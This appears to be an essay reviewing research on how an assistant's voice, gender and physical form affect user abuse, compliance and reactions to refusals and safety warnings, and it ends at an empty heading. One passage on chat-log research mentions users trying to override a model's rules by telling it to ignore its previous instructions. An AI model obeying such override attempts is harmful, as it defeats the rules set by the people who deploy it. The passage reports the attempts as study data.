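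Mahmood and Huang also report that men "preferred" apologetic assistants with feminine voices to those with masculine ones. They base this on how often men visibly reacted, which averaged 1.47 times per task with the feminine voice and 0.61 with the masculine one. But these reactions included frowns and head shakes as well as smiles and nods. Men's ratings of the assistants' warmth, competence and handling of the error showed no significant preference for the feminine voice.

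Mahmood and Huang made the ambiguous voice by raising the pitch of the masculine voice by two semitones, but participants in the main study still rated it as fairly masculine. It averaged 3.93 on a five-point scale from feminine to masculine, although 16 people in a pilot test had placed it near the middle (3.25). Participants also found it more robotic than the other two voices and slightly less warm than the feminine one (3.79 against 4.03).

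Mahmood and Huang see the ambiguous voice's lower warmth rating as a sign that such voices could weaken the stereotype of the warm woman, but the robotic sound may explain the rating just as well. They also counted other moments when the participant and the assistant talked over each other. With the ambiguous voice, these averaged 0.08 per task when the assistant apologised and 0.33 when it offered credit, but the three voices did not differ significantly when averaged over both kinds of reply (p = 0.849). The study therefore gives no good reason to expect an ambiguous voice to reduce interruptions.

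### Exploiting partners labelled female

Interrupting an assistant may be rude, but the assistant loses nothing. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, studied whether people would make an AI partner worse off for their own gain. They recruited 402 people in the UK to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Participants earned points, which the researchers converted into money.

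| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Participant cooperates** | 70 points each | Partner gets 100, participant gets less than 30 |
| **Participant defects** | Participant gets 100, partner gets less than 30 | 30 points each |

A participant earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does. But if both defect, each gets 30 points instead of the 70 they would get if both cooperated.

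Someone who expects their partner to cooperate may defect to exploit them, getting 100 points instead of 70. Someone who expects their partner to defect may also defect, but out of distrust, to protect themselves. To tell these motives apart, Bazazi and colleagues asked participants in every round what they thought their partner would do.

Each participant played eight rounds with partners labelled as human or AI, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. Only the labels differed, because a computer chose every partner's move at random. The table combines the human and AI partners, and its figures are derived from the percentages that Bazazi and colleagues published.

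| Participant's choice | Female label | Male label | Non-binary label | No gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 59% | 40% | 50% | 49% |
| Defected, expecting cooperation (exploitation) | 20% | 11% | 22% | 19% |
| Defected, expecting defection (distrust) | 21% | 49% | 28% | 32% |

People cooperated most with partners labelled female. They exploited these partners almost twice as often as partners labelled male, but about as often as partners with the other two labels. The male label stood out most, because nearly half of participants defected out of distrust when they saw it.

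Participants seem to have exploited partners labelled female more often because they expected more of them to cooperate. About 73% of participants expected a partner labelled female to cooperate, compared with 40% for a partner labelled male. Of those who expected cooperation, about 28% defected anyway, whether the label was female or male, so they were no more willing to exploit a cooperative woman than a cooperative man. This explanation assumes that participants reported their real expectations, but some may have decided to defect first and then given a prediction that justified it.

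The pattern was similar for human and AI partners. Participants cooperated with humans in 50.7% of rounds and with AIs in 47.8%, not a significant difference, but those who defected were more often exploiting their partner when it was an AI (41% compared with 30%). They cooperated less with female AIs than with female humans (55.0% compared with 62.2%, p = 0.038), but this was one of four such comparisons and would not remain significant after correcting for all four. According to the paper's summary, people distrusted male AIs more than male humans, but according to its results section, distrust was most common towards male humans.

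Participants saw an icon and a line of text but never heard a partner speak, so these results concern gender labels rather than voices. Bazazi and colleagues told them that each AI had to "identify" as a gender at the end of its training, which no commercial assistant does. A voice would be a subtler cue than a label, especially since each participant saw eight labels in a row.

If the expectations carry over to voices, they could affect refusals and warnings differently. A user who expects a female-sounding assistant to be accommodating may repeat a request after it refuses, hoping it will give way. The same user may also be more willing to believe that its warnings are meant to help. A male-sounding assistant might be harder to pressure but more likely to arouse suspicion. The game can't test any of this because the partners never refused or advised anything and participants met each one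 only once.

### How often people abuse assistants

Law professor Ramona Vijeyarasa writes in an article for the University of Technology Sydney that a 2025 study found up to 50% of exchanges between people and machines were abusive, while a 2020 study put the figure between 10% and 44%. She also describes a 2023 experiment in which 18% of interactions with a female figure focused on sex, compared with 10% for a male figure and 2% for a robot without a gender.

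The comparison between female and male figures is more than a decade old. *How Can I Help You?* (Pinelli, Sarda and Bry, 2023) cites the same three percentages and credits them to *Gender affordances of conversational agents* (Brahnam and De Angeli, 2012). In their own experiments, Pinelli and colleagues asked people which gender would suit a chatbot in various situations and did not measure abuse, so the "2023 experiment" is probably this citation of the 2012 study.

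Brahnam and De Angeli analysed logs of conversations with nine text chatbots. Six had a human figure (three male and three female), two had a gender but no figure, and one appeared as a robot. To find abuse, they compiled a dictionary of English sexual slang and insults. Users directed more swearing and sexual attention at the female chatbots than at the male ones. The percentages Pinelli and colleagues report for this study cover negative stereotypes as well as sexual attention.

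The 2012 study is evidence that people treated female chatbots worse, but it can't show how much of the difference gender caused. The 2% figure apparently comes from a single robot, which may have differed from the other chatbots in many ways. Users may also have chosen which chatbot to talk to, and someone looking for a sexual conversation would probably have picked a female one. Because these were text chatbots, the study provides no direct evidence about voices.

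The origin of the other two figures is less clear. The UTS article does not explain what the 2025 study counted as an exchange or as abuse, or whose conversations it covered, and "up to 50%" suggests the highest of several results. The 10–44% range is so wide that it probably combines studies that used different methods. Its lower end matches, perhaps by coincidence, a result in *I hate you!* (De Angeli and Brahnam, 2008), which found that 10% of the word stems in people's conversations with a chatbot were abusive. That is not the same as 10% of conversations.

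Reports of abuse can correctly give very different rates, depending on whether they count conversations or messages. Suppose 100 people each send a chatbot ten messages in one conversation, and 20 of them insult it once. Then 20% of the conversations are abusive, but only 2% of the messages are.

The measured rate of abuse also depends on the standard for calling something abusive. *ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) collected 20,710 ratings of 6,837 examples from conversations with three chatbots, or about three ratings per example. For Alana v2, the most abused chatbot, 35% of the examples were rated abusive by at least one annotator, and the figure would have been lower if all the annotators had to agree. Sexual harassment made up about 40% of the abuse in the whole collection, sexism 19% and attacks on the chatbot's intelligence 12%. The chatbot itself was the target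 of 92% of the abuse.

The largest count gives a much lower rate of mistreatment. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, analysed 777,453 English conversations with 25 language models from April to August 2023. They searched users' messages for hostile phrases and used the results of an automatic moderation system. At least one method flagged 4.96% of messages. But many flagged messages did not mistreat the model, for example because the user was writing fiction or asking for offensive jokes. After correcting a narrower set of flags for such errors, Zeng and colleagues estimated that 0.9% of messages mistreated the model.

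Their checks also show that counting words from a list, as Brahnam and De Angeli did, can overcount abuse. Only about one in nine messages flagged for profanity was a user swearing at the model. The 2012 percentages could have a similar problem, although an insult sent to a simple chatbot may be more likely to be aimed at it.

The 0.9% estimate could be too low. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither method had flagged and found some form of mistreatment, broadly defined, in four. The conversations also came from a website for comparing models, which attracted people who wanted to test the models' limits, so rates for a household speaker could be higher or lower.

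The UTS article reports that the female chatbot of Bradesco, a Brazilian bank, received 95,000 sexually harassing messages in a year. Without the total number of messages it received, this count can't be compared with the rate of harassment for any other chatbot. The count also doesn't show whether a male version would have received fewer of these messages.

### Hostility after a refusal

For safety messages, whether a refusal makes people abusive matters more than how often they are abusive overall. Zeng and colleagues found that the odds of a hostile message were about twice as high after a refusal as after other replies (odds ratio 1.97). They controlled for the length of the reply, the stage of the conversation and other factors. When they also controlled for whether the user's previous message had been hostile, the ratio fell to 1.72.

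This doesn't prove that refusals cause hostility. People who ask for things that a model refuses may be more hostile to begin with, and the researchers could not follow individual users across conversations. Their definition of hostility also included attempts to override the model's rules, such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions, so some of the "hostile" users may have been calmly trying another way to get what they wanted. Such attempts are still pushback, and they show more clearly than insults that the user has not heeded the refusal.

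Some users are hostile before a model has said anything. Across 24 models, the share of opening messages that the moderation system flagged as harassment ranged from 0.20% to 7.03%. The share of later messages flagged varied much less, from 0.34% to 2.26%. Zeng and colleagues conclude that differences between models mostly reflect the users they attract. Similarly, if users chose their assistant's voice, a company that found more abuse of its female assistant than its male one could not tell from that alone whether the voice provoked the abuse or abusive users were more likely to choose it.

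Insults and threats become more common as a conversation goes on, whereas attempts to override the rules are most common in the opening message. In conversations with at least 12 user messages, the share of user messages flagged as insulting, threatening or profane rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth. Frustration probably explains some of this, so an assistant that refuses late in a long and unsuccessful conversation may get a worse reaction than one that refuses at the start.

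None of these conversations involved a voice, and Zeng and colleagues did not examine the models' perceived gender. A case from a British church combines a refusal with a female-sounding voice. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment...* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes three days in which a Furhat, a robot head with a face projected from behind, answered visitors' questions about the building and asked them about their visit. The researchers gave it a robotic face but voices with feminine features.

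The robot was programmed, at the church's request or with its agreement, to end a conversation if visitors repeatedly strayed from the subject. When it stopped talking to one group for this reason, one of the visitors called it "a whore".

The insult suggests that this visitor perceived the robot as female, despite its robotic face. It does not show that the voice provoked the abuse, because nobody tested the robot with a male voice. A visitor might have insulted a male robot just as readily with a different word. The group may also have mattered, since people sometimes insult a machine to amuse their friends. Blair and colleagues recorded this single incident in field notes rather than on video. It shows that abuse can follow an assistant's refusal to continue, but not how often it does.

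### Whether any reply reduces abuse

Developers have to decide how an assistant should respond to an insult. It can ignore the insult, change the subject, object, show sympathy or end the conversation. Researchers have mostly compared these responses by asking people what they think or feel about them.

Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, collected existing systems' replies to abuse and asked crowd workers how appropriate they were. Polite refusals scored well with everyone. Ratings of some other replies depended on the rater's age and the severity of the abuse. Systems trained on data mostly scored lower than commercial assistants and rule-based systems, but that comparison predates today's language models.

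These ratings agree with the research on how robots should refuse improper requests, in which people also preferred clear but polite replies. But the raters were onlookers, and someone insulting an assistant may care little about what onlookers find appropriate.

Winkle and colleagues studied a more assertive approach in *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse* (2022). They compared how people in several countries reacted to a female-presenting robot that responded to sexist abuse. Participants rated the robot as more credible when its replies broke with the stereotype of the compliant woman, whatever their own gender or culture. This is encouraging for designers who worry that a female assistant will lose authority by standing up for itself. It is also in tension with role congruity theory, which predicts a penalty for assertive women. However, the ratings do not show that the abuser would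 stop.

Chin, Molefi and Yi studied the abuser's own reaction a little more directly in *Empathy Is All You Need* (2020). They assigned 98 people to insult, threaten or swear at voice assistants that responded with empathy, avoided the subject or retaliated. People felt less angry and more guilty with the empathetic assistant than with the other two. The researchers measured these emotions because earlier work had linked lower anger and greater guilt to less aggression. But the participants were abusive because the experiment required it, so the study could not show whether empathy would make a genuinely angry user stop.

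Apologies are the only kind of reply with some evidence about behaviour, and that evidence conflicts. In the shopping experiment, men and the assistant talked over each other about half as often when it apologised as when it offered credit (0.17 against 0.34 times per task). Mahmood and Huang suggest people may think it rude to interrupt an apology. In Zeng and colleagues' chat logs, by contrast, the search for hostile phrases flagged 3.16% of messages that followed an apology and 1.66% of other messages.

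The difference may arise because the shopping assistant had already corrected its mistake before it apologised. In the chat logs, more than half of the genuine apologies that Zeng and colleagues checked were "deflection-only", meaning the model apologised without fixing the problem. An apology may soothe users who have got what they wanted but annoy those who have not. If so, opening a refusal with "I'm sorry" may do little to calm the user, though it could still make the refusal seem more polite to an onlooker.

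The chat logs can't settle this, because models apologise most when a conversation is already going badly. The link persisted when Zeng and colleagues excluded refusals, and again when they excluded conversations containing attempts to override the rules. Models that apologised more often received less hostility overall, which the researchers attribute to those models being better trained and attracting calmer users. They call for an experiment that varies the apology directly.

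These studies show that some replies get better ratings or leave people feeling guiltier, but not that any reply reduces abuse. A company could test that fairly simply by randomly varying how its assistant answers a user's first insult, then counting how many users insult it again and how many return to a safe task. It would need both counts because a reply could stop the insults by driving abusive users away rather than calming them down. Using male and female voices in the same test would show whether the best reply depends on the assistant's gender.

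### Whether rudeness to assistants spreads to people

UNESCO's report *I'd Blush if I Could* (West, Kraut and Chew, 2019) made the best-known case that abuse of female assistants harms women. The title is a reply Siri used to give when a user called it a sexist name. The report argued that when assistants with women's voices obey orders and respond meekly to insults, they reinforce the idea that women are subservient and will put up with poor treatment, which may teach people to treat women with less respect.

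Part of this argument is well founded. Most voice assistants had female voices by default at the time, and people abused female chatbots. Siri's reply was also hard to defend, whatever its effects. But showing that people are sexist when they talk to machines does not show that these conversations make them more sexist.

Several studies in this area are better evidence that people apply sexism to machines. In Pinelli and colleagues' first experiment, 102 people said what gender would best suit a chatbot in situations such as online banking. They favoured a more masculine chatbot in stereotypically male situations and a more feminine one in stereotypically female ones. The effect depended on their scores on a hostile sexism scale, which measures antipathy towards women and the belief that women seek power over men. A second experiment produced the same results. The chatbots had no gender,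 so the stereotypes must have come from the participants.

The Prisoner's Dilemma results fit the same account, because people treated gendered AIs much as they treated gendered humans. Bazazi and colleagues warn that discrimination against AIs could encourage harmful habits, but they didn't test whether playing with AIs changed how participants later treated people.

In *Who is responsible?*, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) argue more directly for spillover. They say people may form expectations of women from robots that seem female, then blame real women who don't meet them. They cite a study in which the way people interacted with robots influenced how they later interacted with humans. This makes spillover plausible, but it doesn't show that shouting at a female assistant makes someone ruder to women, and Stedtler and Leventi call for more research.

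They also point out that the men who interrupted assistants in the shopping experiment showed no clear tendency to interrupt the feminine voice more than the masculine one. If interrupting a machine becomes a habit, it might affect how men treat everyone, not only women.

Spillover could still exist without showing up in a short experiment. A child may grow up hearing a female-voiced smart speaker obey thousands of orders, while a laboratory study lasts less than an hour. To test for a slow effect, researchers could randomly assign households an assistant with a male or female voice, and with meek or firm replies to insults, for several months. They could then have family members work with unfamiliar men and women and record how often the family members interrupted or dismissed their partners. A difference that appeared only towards women, and only after months with a meek female assistant,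 would strongly support UNESCO's claim.

Designers can drop meek replies to abuse without waiting for such a study. Crowd workers preferred a polite refusal, and Winkle and colleagues' robot became more credible when it stood up for itself. The case for replacing every female voice is weaker, because it depends much more on whether the voice changes how people behave.

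## Whether a face or a body makes people comply

A robot in the room may be harder to ignore than a message on a phone. Researchers have found that people are more willing to carry out an odd request from a robot that is physically present than from the same robot on a screen. A humanlike face or body has less consistent effects. People also sometimes follow robots that are plainly wrong, so greater compliance can make people less safe. Nobody seems to have tested whether the effect of a body differs between assistants perceived as male and those perceived as female.

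### Text, voices, figures and robots

Researchers use "embodiment" to mean several things: whether an assistant speaks or writes, whether it has a figure on a screen, in the room or not at all, and how human that figure looks. A talking humanoid robot differs from a text chatbot in all of these ways, so an experiment that compares only those two can't show whether people complied because of the voice, the physical presence or the humanlike looks.

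Little evidence compares text with speech. In the can-tower experiment by Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, a robot's written protests stopped at least as many people as its spoken ones. *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots* (Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which robots running on language models engaged people more than voice-only or text-only assistants did, but an engaged user may still ignore a warning. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) describes software that attaches an avatar to a commercial voice assistant, so researchers could test the avatar's effect by adding or removing it while keeping the same voice.

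Most research concerns physical robots. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) examines the "embodiment hypothesis", which holds that a physical body measurably changes how people perceive social interactions and how well those interactions go. The hypothesis is not obvious, because most social robots can do their job without touching or moving anything. A tablet could, in principle, tell someone to put down the bleach at much lower cost than a robot.

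### A robot in the room or on a screen

*The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge, Hart and Kim, 2011) reports the best-known test, in which people moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it either way. But when it was in the room, they were more likely to follow its unusual request to throw books away, and they left more space around it.

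Gestures are harder to read on a flat screen, so people watching the video might have misunderstood the robot's instructions. To check this, Bainbridge and colleagues showed one group a video with extra three-dimensional information that made the gestures clear. People still complied more with the robot in the room than with the one on video.

A robot's physical presence may therefore matter most when people have a reason to hesitate. Moving a book is harmless, and people did it for a robot on a screen too, but throwing one away seems wrong. A warning that interrupts a job also gives people a reason to hesitate. It's less clear why presence helped. *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions* (Kidd and Breazeal, 2004) had suggested that a robot's presence could affect whether people believe its information. People may also find it awkward to refuse a robot in front of them, but that awkwardness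 would last only until the robot left.

Kiesler and colleagues (2008) came closer to measuring whether people heed advice. People who heard health advice from a robot in the room were more likely to choose a healthy snack than those who got the same information from a robot on video or an on-screen character. Participants made a real choice, but they didn't have to stop something they had already started.

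*The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* adds a comparison with a voice alone. Its 100 participants solved puzzles with no advice, with random advice from a robot, or with personalised advice from a voice, a robot on video or a robot in the room. People learned most from the robot in the room. The experiment measured learning rather than obedience, but people had to use the advice to benefit from it. Each group had only about 20 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only large differences and may have exaggerated the benefit of having the robot in the room.

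A physical body can also make a message harder to remember. Powers and colleagues (2007) found that people remembered less of a conversation with a real robot than of one with a virtual robot, and suspected that the real robot's novelty had distracted them. Someone who decides not to mix bleach with another cleaner because a robot is watching, but forgets the reason for the warning, may mix them later.

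These results make it harder to interpret the experiments that found no effect of a robot's gender. Many of those experiments used videos, including the ones in which people judged Bob and Alice's refusals and the one with Pepper's male, female and neutral voices. If a robot in the room puts more pressure on people, a difference between male and female robots might appear in person but not on video. Or the pressure might be strong enough to hide any effect of gender.

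A robot can also prevent harm without persuading anyone. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (McClurg, 2025), male university students and staff played a school shooter in a simulation. A robot that raced into the shooter's path with a siren, lights and smoke reduced the number of simulated victims by 46.6% compared with no robot. Adding only the siren and lights to an approaching robot made no significant difference, but adding smoke as well did. The robot got in the shooter's way and blocked the view, so the shooter didn't have to believe or obey it. A household robot that could take the bleach away would also depend much less on its voice.

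### Following a robot that is wrong

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in a staged emergency. A wheeled guide robot first led each participant to a meeting room, making obvious navigation mistakes on the way for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When participants came out, the robot pointed them towards an unfamiliar exit instead of the way they had come in.

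All 26 participants followed the robot, including those who had just seen it get lost. The researchers then ran smaller trials with worse failures. In one, the robot pointed six people towards a dark room that had no visible exit and was partly blocked by furniture. Two tried to go in, two stayed beside the robot until an experimenter fetched them, and two left the way they had come in.

In a real fire, following a robot that had already proved unreliable could be fatal, yet an experiment that measured only compliance would count the first result as a perfect success. The goal is for people to follow good advice and ignore bad advice. A presentation that makes people more obedient may lead them to follow more of both, as the invented figures below illustrate.

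| | Follow the robot when it is right | Follow the robot when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot | 70% | 20% |
| Humanlike robot | 90% | 80% |

Suppose there are 100 emergencies with one person in each, who escapes only by following a robot that is right or ignoring one that is wrong. If the robot is right in 90 of them, 83 people escape with the humanlike robot and 71 with the plain one. If it is right in only 60 of them, 62 people escape with the humanlike robot and 74 with the plain one. The humanlike robot is the better choice only if the robots are right more than 75% of the time.

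Robinette and colleagues' participants didn't seem to adjust to the robot's reliability at all, though the reason is somewhat uncertain. In the first emergency, the exit the robot pointed to could have been a good one, and some people may have guessed that a university would not put them in real danger. The experiment shows that people can trust a robot too much even when it has no human face, but it doesn't show that the robot's body made them follow, because there was no comparison with a lit sign or a recorded voice.

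People can be too compliant outside emergencies as well. ISPR's *Study: Do humans trust robots too much?* describes an experiment in which Serena Booth had a knee-high robot ask passers-by to let it into a secure university building. Only one of 108 participants asked whether it had card access. *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), a paper by Booth and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that three of the 16 people who met the robot alone let it in. When it appeared to be delivering cookies, 16 of 21 did.

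Giving the robot a plausible errand raised compliance from 19% to 76% without any change to its voice or build. Few comparisons between male and female assistants show a difference nearly that large. The samples were small, but the result suggests that people's beliefs about what a robot is for can strongly affect whether they comply.

### Robots in authority

People sometimes obey a robot's orders, though less often than a person's. Cormier and colleagues (2013) had 27 people rename computer files, a tedious task, and urged them to continue whenever they tried to stop. Twelve of the 14 people supervised by a human carried on for the full 80 minutes, compared with six of the 13 supervised by a small humanoid robot, which had no means of keeping them there. People also protested significantly more to the robot, according to McClurg's summary of research on compliance.

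In *Persuasive Robots Should Avoid Authority* (2021), Saunderson and Nejat had a robot suggest answers to difficult memory and attention tasks while acting as either the participant's peer or an authority figure. People followed its suggestions more often when it acted as a peer, though research on people had led the researchers to expect the opposite. The explanations they considered included that people didn't see the robot as a legitimate authority, or felt it threatened their autonomy.

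People seem to find punishment particularly hard to accept from a machine. McClurg cites an experiment by Jois and Wagner in which people were less likely to comply with punishments from a robot, and may not have accepted that it had the authority to punish them. But Sembroski and colleagues found that people complied more when they thought the robot had more authority than the experimenter. Hou and colleagues put each participant in a team with a human and a robot, and whichever of the two had authority was significantly more influential.

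People may accept a robot's authority when someone has given it a clear role but resist when it seems to be exerting power over them, which would reconcile these findings. The emergency robot fits this explanation because its job was to guide people out, and the robot tutor fits it to a lesser degree. This is still a guess because the experiments used such different tasks. It also doesn't easily explain another study McClurg cites, in which people complied more when a robot used coercive language than when it offered a reward.

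If the account is right, a refusal is harder to deliver than a warning. A robot that warns about chlorine gas can act as a knowledgeable helper, but one that refuses to fetch the bleach is exercising power over its owner. Role congruity theory would predict more resistance to a commanding robot that seems female. These studies of authority don't test that prediction. McClurg describes only one compliance study as examining perceived gender, the museum donation experiment, in which the robot made a request and had no authority over anyone.

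### More or less humanlike looks

Agrawal and Williams studied a robot that acted as a security guard. McClurg reports that people complied with it more often when they perceived it as more humanlike. A security guard's order is close to a refusal, since guards often stop people from going where they want. But the finding concerns how people perceived the robot, and obeying it could have influenced that perception. Someone who has just obeyed a robot may prefer to think of it as humanlike.

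Researchers can avoid this problem by changing how the robot looks. McClurg cites four studies that varied how humanlike a robot was and found no significant effect on compliance. In the smaller experiment by Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, a humanoid robot and a wheeled one were about equally successful at stopping people from destroying the can tower. Looks may still have some effect, because a difference of 15 or 20 percentage points can easily go undetected in a study with a few dozen people, but these results make it unlikely that human features reliably produce obedience.

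A robot's words have affected compliance more often. The studies McClurg lists found more compliance with negative language than with positive, with emotional language than with logical, and with social language than with functional. Two studies found no significant difference between a playful and a factual tone, but Goetz and colleagues found that people complied more when the tone matched the seriousness of the task. A cheerful face and voice might therefore suit a cookery assistant's ordinary tasks but not a warning about poisonous gas.

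Workers in a focus group for *Communicating Through Avatars in Industry 5.0* (2025) discussed an on-screen avatar that could, among other things, remind factory workers of safety rules. One thought instructions would feel much more personal from an avatar than from another document. But a participant complained that the avatar always looked neutral. A face that stays calm whatever happens could make a warning seem less urgent than the same words without a face. Some participants feared that an avatar's voice would be hard to understand, especially if several were talking at once. These were opinions, and the workers didn't have to decide whether to obey the avatar.

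### Paying Johan and Johanna

A 2026 experiment by researchers at the University of Limerick, SKEMA Business School and the University of Zurich varied both how human an AI assistant looked and its gender. Landymore (2026) reports in *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents* that 189 people worked on tasks in a virtual-reality office with AI assistants in different forms, including a text chatbot and a desktop robot with no face or movement. The most humanlike was an avatar that sat beside the participant, either as a man called Johan or as a woman called Johanna. Participants then divided real money between themselves and the assistant.

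People trusted the humanlike avatars more than the chatbot and the robot, paid them more, and gave them more credit for the work. Among the avatars, people paid Johan more than Johanna for the same tasks. Bhutia (2026), in *AI Gender Bias*, reports that Johan received 10.25% more, while Landymore reports that Johanna received 10.25% less. These figures differ slightly, since 10.25% more for Johan would mean about 9.3% less for Johanna, but both put the gap at roughly a tenth. Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) reports that people also tended to trust the male-presenting agents more.

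Participants said that the assistant's gender didn't matter to them and that they preferred AI that was clearly not human, but what they paid suggested the opposite. Designers who ask users what sort of assistant they want could therefore be misled, as could researchers who rely on ratings to show that gender has no effect.

However, the pay gap may not be due to gender alone, because Johan and Johanna differed in more than one respect. IBTimes UK's *AI Gender Pay Gap Exposed as Female-Looking Agent Is Paid 10.25% Less* (2026) reports that names, voices and avatars all influenced how people responded. Participants also saw Johan as more humanlike, and they generally paid humanlike assistants more, so he may have earned more partly because his avatar or voice was more convincing. Alternatively, people may have seen him as more humanlike because he was male, in which case gender would still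 be responsible. Testing several male and several female avatars, matched in advance for how human they looked, would help to separate these explanations.

The higher pay for humanlike avatars may also have reflected their novelty. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Humanlike AI*, which describes earlier research with Johan and Johanna, reports that users were surprised and amazed to see an AI agent in a virtual office. Such reactions may fade once people have worked with one for a month. Everything in the office was virtual, including the desktop robot, so the experiment tested humanlike looks but not physical presence.

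Paying an assistant is also very different from obeying it. Participants decided on payment after the work, so they were judging what the assistant had contributed. Someone could undervalue Johanna's work and still stop at once when she warned of a danger. Other experiments involving money had the opposite result. Men gave to the female robot more often in the Boston museum, and people cooperated most with partners labelled female in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the museum visitors were responding to a request and the players were trying to predict a partner's move, so none of the three experiments measured whether people heed a warning.

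### Testing gender and bodily form together

Researchers would have to vary both gender and body, and measure compliance, to find out whether a body changes the effect of gender. The museum experiment measured compliance with male and female voices, but only with a robot in the room. The Limerick experiment varied gender only for its humanlike avatars and measured payment. Other studies of physical presence compared being in the room with appearing on a screen, but didn't vary gender.

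Vonschallen and colleagues note that earlier studies of robots that run on language models had not measured whether people changed their decisions to match a robot's suggestions. In their own pilot, the humanoid robot Pepper used a version of GPT-4 to advise 12 people. Participants divided 100 Swiss francs among three fictional charities, 20 school lessons among five subjects, and 400 grams of food among five types of ingredient. Each time, the robot argued for the option they had given the least, and they could then revise their allocation.

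In a pilot with 12 people in three conditions, the robot Pepper wore a dark formal jacket and glasses for some participants to suggest competence. In one condition, its instructions also described the outfit. The pilot was too small to show whether the clothes had an effect. In interviews, participants responded well to polite, reasoned suggestions and expressive gestures, but wanted arguments better tailored to them. The method could suit an experiment on gender because it records how far each person moves towards the robot's advice.

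The pilot also revealed a practical problem for warnings, because Pepper took about three seconds to reply and couldn't listen while it was talking. A three-second delay is a nuisance in a discussion of charities, but it gives someone enough time to pour bleach into a toilet. A robot that can't hear interruptions may also keep explaining a danger to someone who has just said they need help.

Researchers can change a robot's gender, at least through its voice, without changing anything else about it. *A Matter of Height* (2025) did the same with height, using a modular robot that could be made 95 or 132 centimetres tall while the rest of its design stayed the same. The researchers told participants that the experiment was over, then sent in the robot with a tablet inviting them to answer up to 300 more questions, and counted how many they volunteered for. An experiment on gender could play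 several male and female voices through one robot body and, for other participants, through a loudspeaker in the same place.

Such an experiment would need many people. Suppose male and female voices stop the same share of people when played through a loudspeaker, but differ by 15 percentage points when they come from a robot. Researchers would need about 350 participants to detect the difference with the robot, and about 1,400 to show that it is larger than the difference with the loudspeaker, because both differences are uncertain. At half an hour each, 1,400 laboratory visits would take 700 hours, whereas an online study could show that many people a video in a day.

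## Choosing a voice and appearance for safety messages

Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a home assistant how much ibuprofen to take for a sore knee. The assistant warns that taking the two together can cause serious bleeding. The user replies that one tablet didn't help and asks for a higher dose. The assistant refuses and tells them to call a pharmacist.

A designer has at least six options. The assistant could use the voice users expect for the task, a gender-ambiguous voice, a voice that contradicts the stereotype, or one the user has chosen. The designer could also keep the voice and change the message, or have the assistant switch to a distinct alert for danger. *The Robots are Coming! But Should They be Gendered?* (Schiebinger, 2019) gives a similar list for robots, but its aim is to make robots popular without reinforcing inequality, not to get people to heed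 them.

### Matching the voice to the task

A designer could match a robot's apparent gender to what people expect for its role. *Gender and Robots* (2022), a literature review, describes an experiment by Tay and colleagues in which 163 people preferred a healthcare robot that seemed female and a security robot that seemed male. Rhim and colleagues found that a robot communicated more effectively with a male voice for functional tasks and a female voice for social ones.

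In the medicine case, the warning resembles healthcare, while the refusal is more like security because it stops the user from getting something. The evidence doesn't justify using a woman's voice for the warning and a man's voice to refuse the higher dose a few seconds later, as strict matching would require. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) reports a study by Tolmeijer and colleagues in which people trusted female voices more in assistance tasks than in compliance tasks. That result compares tasks, so it doesn't show that people trust men more than women to enforce a rule. Studies of medical advice have also had conflicting results about which gender people trust more, so a designer wouldn't know which voice to choose even for the warning.

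Matching may matter more when the subject is intimate. In *Designing Around Stigma*, Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave 13 college women in Pakistan a WhatsApp chatbot that answered questions about menstrual health. Over two weeks, the women and the chatbot exchanged 403 messages. The researchers had not given the chatbot a gender, but some Urdu verb forms reveal the speaker's gender, and the chatbot used the feminine "karungi" ("I will do"). One woman had hesitated to ask personal questions because she didn't know whether the chatbot was male or female. Once she decided it was female, she felt comfortable and started asking.

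Her comfort could affect safety, because an assistant can warn only about the medicines and symptoms a user mentions. But this is one woman's account, and nobody tested a version that used masculine verbs. Several other participants called the chatbot a machine, a robot or AI. The result also may not extend to less intimate questions, such as one about a sore knee. Shahnawaz and colleagues cite a finding that about 95% of women in Pakistan prefer a female gynaecologist, for reasons that include modesty and family pressure.

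The researchers suggest presenting such a chatbot as a "female" helper, but warn that this could encourage users to rely on it too much or forget that it is a machine that can be wrong. Several participants checked its answers on Google. One took medicine for period pain for the first time after the chatbot said it was safe, though she chose a medicine she already knew.

### Using a gender-ambiguous voice

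A gender-ambiguous voice might avoid stereotypes altogether. *Can a gender-ambiguous voice reduce gender stereotypes in human-robot interactions?* (2023) points out that designers can easily change a robot's voice, but often can't change its body or job. The change may also have little downside, since the *Systematic Review* reports that ambiguous voices did not affect users' trust.

However, many listeners still hear an ambiguous voice as a man or a woman. *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021) argues that a genderless voice is redundant if the rest of the design gives the assistant a gender. A woman's name or a nurse's manner could do this for the home assistant, as could Urdu verbs that reveal the speaker's gender. Ambiguous voices are also unfamiliar, and people have judged products less favourably when such a voice described them. The assistant should therefore use the voice every day, so that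 the user doesn't first hear it in a warning about bleeding.

The *Systematic Review* also mentions a proposal for assistants to pick a voice at random or switch between voices. Random choice would stop users as a whole from associating refusals with one gender, but each user would still hear a particular voice. Switching voices between the warning and the refusal could sound like a second speaker.

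### Contradicting the stereotype

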